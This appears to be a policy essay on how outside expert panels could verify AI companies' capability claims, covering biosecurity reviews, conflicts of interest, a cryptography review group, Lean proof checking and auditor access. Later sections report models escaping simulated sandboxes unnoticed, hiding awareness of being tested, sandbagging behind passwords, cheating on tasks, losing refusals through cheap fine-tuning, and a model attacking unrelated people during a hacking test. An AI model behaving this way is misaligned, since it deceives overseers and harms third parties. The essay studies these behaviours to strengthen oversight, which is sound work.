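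The National Academies committee knew that these findings would become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy. The government would watch for particular datasets and abilities and reassess the risk whenever one appeared. One trigger was an AI model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus that can copy itself.

The report came out in March 2025. That September, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, Hie's group and its collaborators announced that AI had written working genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. The researchers built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society. The committee's view had been common. McCarty wrote in *AI-Designed Phages* that until then there had been little evidence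 that AI could design a viable genome.

Did this overturn the third finding? The models worked from a natural phage as a template, so a strict reader could deny that they designed a virus "from scratch". Whether they met the committee's trigger depends on "predictably". About one design in 19 worked:

chance that at least one of n designs works = 1 − (1 − 16/300)ⁿ

If the designs succeed or fail independently, building 55 of them gives a 95 percent chance of at least one success, which seems predictable enough for anyone who can afford to build that many.

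The statement about data has held up least well. The genomes of thousands of natural phages were already public, and they were enough. A strategy that relies on new datasets for early warning would have missed this, because nobody had noticed what the existing data made possible. The committee's reasoning holds up better for viruses that infect people. Hie's group deliberately left viruses of animals and plants out of the models' training data, and researchers still know far too little about which genetic changes make a virus more harmful or contagious.

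The finding on toxins has held up. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and that an update caught most of them. The warning about laboratory work has also held up. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that someone still has to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it is useful.

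The committee's exclusion of chatbots was a limitation that mattered more than any single finding. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology in which OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Such results bear on who could make use of a design, though they do not show that a novice could grow a virus. The committee had never looked at these models, so it did not contradict the results. A quick reader of the press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), might well miss that "AI-enabled biological tools" excludes ChatGPT.

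The report's effect on policy is hard to find. President Trump had revoked Biden's order two months before the report appeared. The committee wanted the US AI Safety Institute to help run the if-then strategy, but the institute soon got a new name and a different mission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the White House issued a new policy on high-risk biological research in July 2026, but years of argument over laboratory accidents would be enough to explain that policy even without the report.

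### Very little testing

The other societies have mostly engaged less directly with the evidence. ACM issued principles for generative AI in 2023. IEEE writes standards for designing AI systems and polls technology executives about trends. In 2025 the Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for American computing researchers, held roundtables and then published *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), which presents its authors' own ideas. Britain's Royal Society reviewed AI's effects on research in 2024, drawing largely on interviews and workshops.

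In October 2023, the Royal Society also ran a test with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, in which about 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science tried to make Meta's Llama 2 produce scientific disinformation. The exercise was small and required no confidential information from Meta, because anyone could download the model, but the students could report what the model did.

| Work | Type | Basis |
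|---|---|---|
| Landau and colleagues, 1994 | Review of public material | Unclassified sources and the members' knowledge |
| USACM, 1994 | Position statement | The committee's reading of that review |
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Expert discussion | Calls, emails and one meeting |
| Royal Society, 2023 | New testing | About 40 students and one model |
| AAAI, 2025 | Expert essays and opinion survey | 25 panel members, 15 other contributors and 475 respondents |
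| National Academies, 2025 | Literature review | Published research, meetings and a commissioned paper |
| CCC, 2025 | Expert essay | Roundtables with researchers |

Mathematicians have gone further and marked AI's work, though not through a society study. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official markers gave Google DeepMind's system 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. The contest's president said the organisers could confirm that the proofs were correct but could not check how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped. In November 2026 a group of cryptographers also assessed results from one of Anthropic's models.

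A literature review can be a good way to check a claim about a whole field, but it works poorly for a new frontier model because the company's own system card is usually the only literature on the day of release.

### Who has no ties?

AI companies employ or fund a large share of the people who could sit on a panel. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2021 that about half of the computer science professors with traceable funding at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies.

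The societies have their own ties to technology companies. Google provides the $1 million for ACM's Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and technology companies sponsor the big AI conferences. AAAI's president was a Microsoft employee when it commissioned its 2009 panel and an IBM employee when it commissioned its 2025 panel. Horvitz led the first panel, sat on the second, spoke to the National Academies' committee and co-wrote the toxin study that later supported one of the committee's findings.

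Four of the 25 members of AAAI's 2025 panel listed a technology company as an employer, as did 5 of the 15 other contributors. Nobody listed OpenAI or Anthropic. The list gives affiliations but not other interests, so these counts are a minimum. Milind Tambe, for example, is listed under Harvard University but also directed a research programme at Google. AAAI added a disclaimer that the findings were the members' opinions and not their employers'.

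The National Academies have stricter rules. When a federal agency will use their advice, the law requires them to publish committee members' names and biographies for comment. The Academies must also try to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless the Academies disclose the conflict and judge it unavoidable. ACM also has detailed conflict rules, but they mostly cover who may review papers or judge prizes.

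The biographies in the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use* show why such rules matter. The report's list of members gives Heidi Howard's affiliation as University College Cork, but she also led Google DeepMind's tests of whether language models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Another member worked for Microsoft, a third consulted for it, and a fourth had briefly taken part in research for OpenAI as an outside expert. Co-chair Lynda Stuart may have had the most direct interest, though an academic one, because she ran the Institute for Protein Design, which makes some of the leading tools of the kind the committee was judging.

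It isn't clear which way such ties would push a panel, because a company may want people to think its model is both brilliant and harmless. AAAI's ethics chapter mentions a suspicion that companies emphasize extreme dangers to make their work seem more important, but says they probably don't gain from a story in which their product ends humanity.

Defenders of these arrangements reply that a panel without such members would know too little. This argument has considerable merit. Howard had run the kind of test that most biologists have only read about, and nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model works for one of a few companies. If AAAI had barred company employees, its AGI chapter would have lost two of its three outside contributors, one from Google and one from Microsoft.

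But this is a better reason to hear from company experts than to give them a vote. John Jumper of Google DeepMind briefed the National Academies' committee without joining it. The air-capture developers also briefed the APS panel without joining it, and then reviewed its draft. A panel also needs experts outside AI research, such as virologists for claims about biological weapons and security engineers for claims about hacking. Many of them have never worked for an AI company.

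Employees of a rival company are a harder case. In Pham-Kanter's study of American drug committees, ties to several competing companies were not associated with a bias towards the drug's maker. A Google engineer judging a claim by Anthropic would have the right expertise and little reason to favour Anthropic, but might have some reason to be too critical.

University researchers can depend on a developer without drawing a salary from it, because the company may give them grants, free computing time or early access to a model, and can stop doing so. AAAI's ethics chapter left open whether partnerships with industry would create too large a conflict of interest. A list of employers would not show this support, so a panel on AI would also have to publish its members' grants, computing credits and shares, which is more than Charles Schwartz asked of the physicists in 1974.

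## Can outside experts check an AI claim fast enough to matter?

Studies by scientific societies are slow. The 1975 reactor study took a year, and the 1987 laser study took 21 months. The 2003 study of boost-phase missile defence took more than two and a half years, counting from the committee that proposed it, and one Senate adviser thought it arrived too late to be of much use. Even the 30-page reports that the American Physical Society described in 2013 took a year each.

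AI companies replace their models much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November, which is two successors in about five months. If that pace held, a study as long as the laser one would span

21 months ÷ 2.5 months per release ≈ 8 releases

and that counts only one line of models from one company. The 2003 study would have spanned at least twelve.

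Some findings about an AI model stay useful after a new one comes out. If a panel shows that a model can do something dangerous, its successors probably can too. Findings that a model can't do something go out of date faster. For example, the National Academies' finding on AI-designed viruses was in doubt within six months of publication.

How quickly experts need to check a claim also depends on who needs the answer. Congress can spend years on a law, so a two-year study may still be in time. A bank that hears its encryption may be broken wants an answer within days. In November 2026, experts checked two AI results in mathematics at roughly that speed.

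### A lattice attack and a new panel

Lattice cryptography hides secrets in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes such grids as easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard without one. In a common version, an attacker sees many equations about a list of secret numbers, and each equation has a small error added. Nobody knows a fast way to recover the numbers, although school algebra would be enough if the equations had no errors.

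Designers often give the equations a repeating pattern, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker. Two standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are based on these "structured" lattices: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both should resist quantum computers, which could one day break older methods such as RSA. ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

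On 16 November 2026, around the time of a workshop on lattices at MIT, Anthropic sent several cryptographers a set of lattice results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Many of the workshop's attendees soon appeared on the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, publicized the group in a post on X. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that he then called it "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group".

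The public has little information to judge that. On its website, CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, but does not name a funder or explain who chose the members. Otto also found no rules there for selecting incidents or publishing findings. Four members list a company among their affiliations, and none lists Anthropic or OpenAI.

Some members had an intellectual stake, however. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped to design both NIST standards. He and another member, Chris Peikert, were also two of the three people who in 2010 introduced one of the structured problems under attack. They had good reason to hope the standards would survive, but they were also among the people best able to see how the attack might be improved.

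CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on 30 November, the same evening as Anthropic's papers and two weeks after the group's members first saw the results. In those two weeks, members also did some work of their own, using AI models to make the attack more efficient and estimate the resources it would need.

The attack needs a quantum computer, and its advantage appears only at very large sizes. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Let n be the size of each structured piece of the lattice. Suppose the best older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(16 × log₂ n):

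| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² steps | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ steps |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁷⁰⁴ steps |

When n is small, the new attack needs far more operations than older attacks, but that number grows so much more slowly with n that the new attack eventually needs fewer. NIST's standards never reach that point because they keep n at 256 and gain security by using more pieces. CIRG estimated that attacking even the weakest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

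The group therefore advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a much smaller quantum computer could break the systems they use now. It also wanted them to choose the highest security level they could, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and make each method easy to replace. It urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

CIRG was more cautious than Anthropic. The company wrote in an announcement that it had tested whether the method could become a practical threat and that "it could not" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). CIRG expected improvements soon and left open whether they would endanger the standards. This is modest evidence that CIRG was independent, since a panel under Anthropic's control would probably have repeated the company's reassurance.

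The group did rely on Anthropic for one important point. It wrote that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in attacks using ordinary computers, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Martin reported both as the panel's own findings, although its 21 cryptographers had not said they tested either claim. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. A panel would need this information to judge such claims for itself.

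### Rumours, and a second set of discoveries

The secret almost got out before the two weeks were over. By 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". False reports spread that RSA had been broken. According to Mowshowitz, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a scrambled version of the paper's title on 29 November, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning.

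CIRG's launch added to the alarm. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, found it ironic that people took the existence of a group set up to give measured advice as a sign of catastrophe.

Once the statement was out, the press was mostly calm. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) told readers there was no reason to worry. A day later, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, said the attack did not break lattice cryptography. NPR reached the same conclusion but made a small error, giving the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ figure as the number of quantum bits in the computer rather than the number of operations.

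On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to switch to them faster. CIRG can't take much credit for the call to switch faster, because by then NIST was also responding to a National Security Agency (NSA) warning about something else.

A day earlier, the NSA and two other American agencies had disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Experts again had to urge calm, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately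 found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when.

Outsiders could not check those weaknesses because nobody had published them. CIRG quickly and openly checked the result that was safe to publish, while officials and the companies handled the more urgent weaknesses in private. There may have been good reasons for keeping them private, but it means a list of successful rapid checks will tend to leave out the dangerous cases.

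### Checking a proof too long to read

Ten days before the lattice papers appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread. The proof ran to 17 million lines, which would take about 46 years to read at 1,000 lines a day.

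Nobody had to read the proof, because it was written in Lean, a language for stating mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A human or AI supplies a formal statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions or earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. The kernel could have a bug, but other people have written separate checkers that can test the same proof.

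What Lean can't determine is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. The hypothesis can be put like this:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½

If someone defined ζ(s) to always equal 1, it would have no zeros, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a worthless theorem. Other mistakes are less obvious. For example, Lean defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0, so a careless definition can behave oddly in the cases that matter. People also have to check that the proof has no gaps left to fill in later and adds no new axioms, since a new axiom could assume the result.

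This takes far less reading than the proof. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, had for years contained a definition of the zeta function and a statement of the hypothesis, so checkers had a version for comparison that nobody had written to suit this proof.

The day after the proof was released, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed that it proves a more general version of the hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, which his checks also confirmed. A person reading 1,000 lines a day could finish that version in about eleven weeks.

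Checking a mathematical proof has sometimes taken much longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain that it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to turn it into a proof that a computer could check.

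The quick checks in November established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they did not measure what Claude can do. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as recalling that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Only the project's records could show how much of the work was Claude's.

### What made the checks quick

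The Riemann hypothesis is a precise claim, and all the evidence for it fits in a file that anyone can copy and test. In 2011, the air-capture developers complained that the APS panel had used the wrong method. Alpöge could not make that complaint about the checkers, because mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof.

The lattice attack had some of the same advantages. Anthropic published Lean proofs with its papers, although Martin noted that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers' wording. But as Knodel points out, a theorem about very large lattices does not show how safe anyone's messages are. CIRG's members had to work out how much computation the attack would need against real standards and guess how far others might improve it, which is why they needed two weeks when the Lean community needed a day. They called the result an initial assessment.

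Some checks also look quicker than they were. HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its authors withdrew it 17 hours after the public learned of an attack that Anthropic had found. But *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, in the newsletter qtonicquantum, reports that Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, weeks earlier. Most of the checking therefore happened before the attack became public.

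### Hacking and biological weapons

Claims about dangerous abilities are not all equally hard to check.

| Claim | Precise? | Evidence outsiders can test? | Agreement on what counts as proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Yes | Yes, the whole proof | Yes |
| A model found a way to break into a named program | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not in public until there is a fix | Mostly |
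| A model has no new ability to hack | Not without defining "new" | Only by testing the model | No |
| A model would help a novice make a known biological weapon | Not without defining "help" and "novice" | Partly, through trials with people | No |

A working break-in is close to proof that an AI model can break into a program. The model's developer can give the code to an expert, who runs it on a copy of the program to see whether it works. An expert who knows the software might finish in an afternoon. Matt Blaze did something similar in 1994 when he showed how to defeat the Clipper chip.

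Judging whether that makes the model dangerous takes longer, because it depends on how many other programs have similar flaws, how quickly their owners install fixes, and whether attackers could have found the flaws anyway. And if a company reports that its model can't hack in new ways, it has no code to give outside experts to check.

Biological claims are harder to check quickly than the mathematical ones. The most direct test of whether a model helps novices is to give some of them the model and others only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless version of the laboratory work. Suppose 10 percent would succeed without the model and 20 percent with it. The experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Recruiting and training 400 novices, and giving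 them weeks in a laboratory, would take longer than the two and a half months between releases.

A written test is much faster. Evaluators could put SecureBio's virology questions to a new model in a day. But experts disagree about how well such scores predict success in the lab, so a quick result leaves most of the original question open.

A panel could still separate the parts of a claim it can check quickly from those that take longer. It could confirm within days that a model gets a given score or that a filter stops a given set of requests. It would then have to say plainly that these facts support a claim about harm only with further assumptions. CIRG did roughly this when it accepted the mathematics of the attack but treated the future of the standards as an open question.

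### Getting ready before the claim arrives

Scientific societies spend much of a study's time approving the proposal, raising money and appointing people. A standing panel could do most of this once. It could publish its members' interests, raise money that isn't tied to a particular verdict, and agree with companies on how it will handle confidential material.

A standing panel would also attract less attention. CIRG's website caused alarm because it was new. If the group had been issuing routine statements for two years, people would have speculated less about another one marked "forthcoming".

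Having experienced people ready is not enough to make a review fast. The NRC's 1977 review panel included three veterans of the APS reactor study, and it still took 14 months. CIRG was quick partly because its question was narrow. Its members also all came from one field, whereas a panel on AI might have to check a claim about viruses and, two months later, one about power grids. Such a panel would probably need a small permanent core and a long list of specialists who had agreed to be called.

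A permanent panel creates its own biases. Members who depend on a company for early access may hesitate to offend it, and those who have published a verdict may defend it. Frederick Lamb's missile-defence group may have had the second problem in 2022. Fixed terms would help with both problems, although the panel would lose some experience each time a member left.

Interim reports would give the public some information while the slower work continues, but a hurried report may be wrong, and people may remember only the first version. The APS spent two years on its 2022 study and still had to withdraw it. A panel with only two weeks should expect to make more mistakes, so it should state which points it has checked and which it has taken from the company, and set a date to review its findings.

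A slower study can also stay useful longer if its question covers a class of models. The 2003 missile study was still useful twenty years later because the limits it identified applied to any rocket with a similar burn time. AI has no measurement as reliable as burn time, and a model can be weak in one area and very strong in another. If a panel defined its class by a test score, a later model might fall outside that class in a way nobody had thought to measure.

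Testing methods are probably a safer subject for review than individual models, because companies change their methods less often. A panel could ask whether a company's tests would detect a model that was deliberately performing below its ability, or how much effort testers should make before they report that an ability is absent. The APS reactor group's objection to the draft *Reactor Safety Study* still applied to the final version, because Rasmussen's team had kept most of the method.

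A panel that spent two weeks on every release from three companies, each releasing a model every two and a half months, would be busy for about 29 weeks a year. Physicists with other full-time jobs wrote the APS studies, but volunteers could not keep up that pace. The panel would need to have paid staff or issue statements only when a company changed its claim about what its models can do.

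## What access to AI models would a panel need, and could it get it?

Even a standing panel with paid staff could check only what an AI company let it see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only question a model and read its answers will miss problems they could find by looking inside it or reading the company's documents. The access a panel needs depends on the claim. The table lists the kinds of access, from what anyone can buy to what only the developer has.

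| Access | What a panel could confirm | What it could refute |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product can do a task, or its filters stop a given set of requests | "The product can't do this" |
| A version without refusals | The model can do a dangerous task when it cooperates | "The model can't do this", when the public version only declines |
| Reasoning and internal activity | How the model reached an answer | "It was trying its best" |
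| Fine-tuning (extra training) | An ability stays absent after training meant to bring it out | "It has no hidden abilities" |
| The developer's test records | How many tries a success took, and how hard testers looked for an ability | "We saw no incidents" |
| Staff interviews | How much people steered the model, and which risks they considered | "We considered every serious risk" |
| Unreleased models | A claim about a model that the public can't use yet | A reassurance, while the company can still delay the release |

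### What each level adds

A panel can answer some questions from public evidence alone. After Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) gathered what others had published about the model and found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws but no clear practical gain in finding them.

Testing the public product is a poor way to learn what a model can't do. Claude Fable 5 passes some risky requests to a weaker model, so a panel that asked it to write an attack might evaluate the weaker model's response instead. A company can also close the account of anyone who keeps sending such requests.

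A version without refusals separates "can't" from "won't". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described a relevant experiment in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without setting off an alarm. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the model still refused in 64 percent of runs. In the least protected sandbox, it got out unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. If the same refusal rate applied there, the share of all runs would be

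0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16 percent

The 45 percent figure is better evidence of what the model can do, while the 16 percent figure is a better guide to what it would do if somebody asked. Turning off the safeguards evidently did not remove the refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model, so a panel would have to ask for a version with neither the safeguards nor the trained refusals.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full text might reveal that a model gave up on purpose or looked up the answer. However, this text is becoming less informative. When AISI had models answer maths problems without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute ones. A panel could look for the unwritten steps in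 the numbers that the model's network computes as it works, but the tools for interpreting those numbers are still imprecise.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, and removed most of its refusals. Fine-tuning can also expose hidden abilities. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. A panel could use this method to test Anthropic's claim that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities. The method might work less well on a model that had learned by itself to hide an ability. With enough examples, the panel would be teaching the model a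 new skill instead of exposing a hidden one.

A panel could do all of this without permission on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models usually trail the leading closed ones by some months. If a panel found that an open model could do something dangerous, it would have good reason to doubt a company that said its newer and stronger model could not.

A panel would need the developer's test records to see how many attempts were made, because a company that announces three successes may have made five attempts or 5,000. Preparing records for outsiders can also expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material to share with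 the testing group METR in August noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. No panel could read that many transcripts, so it would have to read random samples and use AI to review the rest, preferably a different company's model.

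Staff can explain decisions that were never written down, such as why testers stopped when they did. A panel can also use interviews to look for risks that employees raised but managers left out of a report. But employees may hold back to protect their careers or comply with confidentiality agreements. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB-53, protects certain employees who report dangers internally or to the authorities, but it doesn't protect them for talking to a scientific society.

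Some claims concern a model that nobody outside the company can use. CIRG, the cryptographers' group, could check the lattice attack that an unreleased Claude model had found in 2026, but it could not check what else that model had tried. A panel with early access might also test a version that differs from the final one. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* points to a substantial gap between the early Mythos Preview that AISI first tested and the final version. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that, about a month after the launch, a newer version solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A panel would have to state exactly which version it had tested.

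### What 300 failures can show

Even with full access, a panel will find it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because the result depends on how testers try to elicit it. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 got 18 percent of a set of arithmetic word problems right. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the same model got 79 percent. Testers today can also add software tools, more time to think, repeated tries and teams of agents. Attackers can keep looking for better methods long after the testers have published.

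Suppose a panel tries 300 times to get a model to do something dangerous, and every try fails. The panel wants the highest success rate, p, that is still reasonably compatible with this. By the usual 95 percent standard, it is the rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1 percent

That sounds reassuring until many people use the model. At a rate of 1 percent, 100,000 tries would produce

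100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 successes

The true success rate could be zero, since 300 failures set only an upper limit. By the same rule, 440 reactor-years without a core melt proved little in 1979. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the panel would need about 300,000 tries without a success. It could run that many if a computer marked the answers, but hardly if each try took a day in a laboratory.

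The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If the panel ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the model always did the same thing on a given task, the panel would have only 30 independent results, and the limit would rise to about 10 percent. The limit applies only to tries like the panel's. If all 300 used weak prompts, they would set no limit on what a skilled attacker with better prompts could do.

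A panel would have to decide for itself how much testing effort is enough, because it could not look up the answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems and that the science has no stable consensus yet. The panel would also have to publish its stopping point, along with the prompts, the tools, the number of tries and the hours of expert time. One useful check is to give the same testers a model with a known hidden ability and see whether they find it.

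### When the model suspects a test

Repeated tries are also less informative if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's December 2026 findings. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or that it changed its behavior.

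But it shows how bad the problem could be. Imagine that a panel gives a model 300 chances to misbehave and it behaves well every time. If the model suspects a test in 96 percent of the runs, and always behaves well when it does, only 12 runs are informative:

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p ≈ 22 percent

In the worst case, the upper limit has risen from 1 percent to 22 without a single bad result.

Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without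 it and 53 percent with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong explanation lowered its score. This fits peralice's result fairly well, because that extra line had told Fable what the benchmark measured. A panel therefore can't assume that tests always make a model look better than it is, and it should keep the purpose of a test out of the prompt.

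A model's answers do not reliably show whether it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the Washington policy institute IAPS, says that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to get better at concealing such suspicions. Apollo received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second one two days later, less than two weeks before the release. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* points out that Apollo cited the model's awareness of testing as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

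Access to a model's internals helps here. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators used tools that interpret the network's activity, and found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts the model's awareness of being tested seemed to affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not reporting whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A panel with the same access could try to find out by suppressing the activity linked to suspicion and running the test again. Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and saw more misbehaviour in some cases.

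Bad behaviour is still informative when a model suspects a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Similarly, a working attack shows that a model can write one, whatever it believed about the setting.

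### Five outsiders and a secret cipher

In 1993 the US government let outside experts inspect Skipjack, the cipher in the Clipper chip, while keeping its design secret from the public. Critics feared that the NSA, which designed the cipher, had built in a backdoor. NIST invited 11 experts, who would need security clearances and could publish their findings as long as they did not reveal how the cipher worked. Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* that six declined.

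The other five first met on 21 June and published their findings on 28 July in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). The NSA's own evaluation had occupied dozens of people, many for a year or more. The five could not repeat it in two three-day meetings and some work in between, so they concentrated on reviewing how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran their own tests on an NSA computer, with help from NSA staff. One of the five, David Maher of AT&T, was then working on his company's use of the chip in a secure telephone.

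They found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. They also estimated how long it would take before trying every key became affordable. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the day, and each extra bit doubles the work. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993 after

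24 × 1.5 = 36 years

The government declassified the cipher on 24 June 1998, which let cryptanalysts check the verdict. *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) lists a first set of notes dated the next day. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds, and the group could already attack a version with 16. About a week later they had broken a 32-round version that lacked three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations, which are simple steps that combine two pieces of data. That attack would take a personal computer a few seconds.

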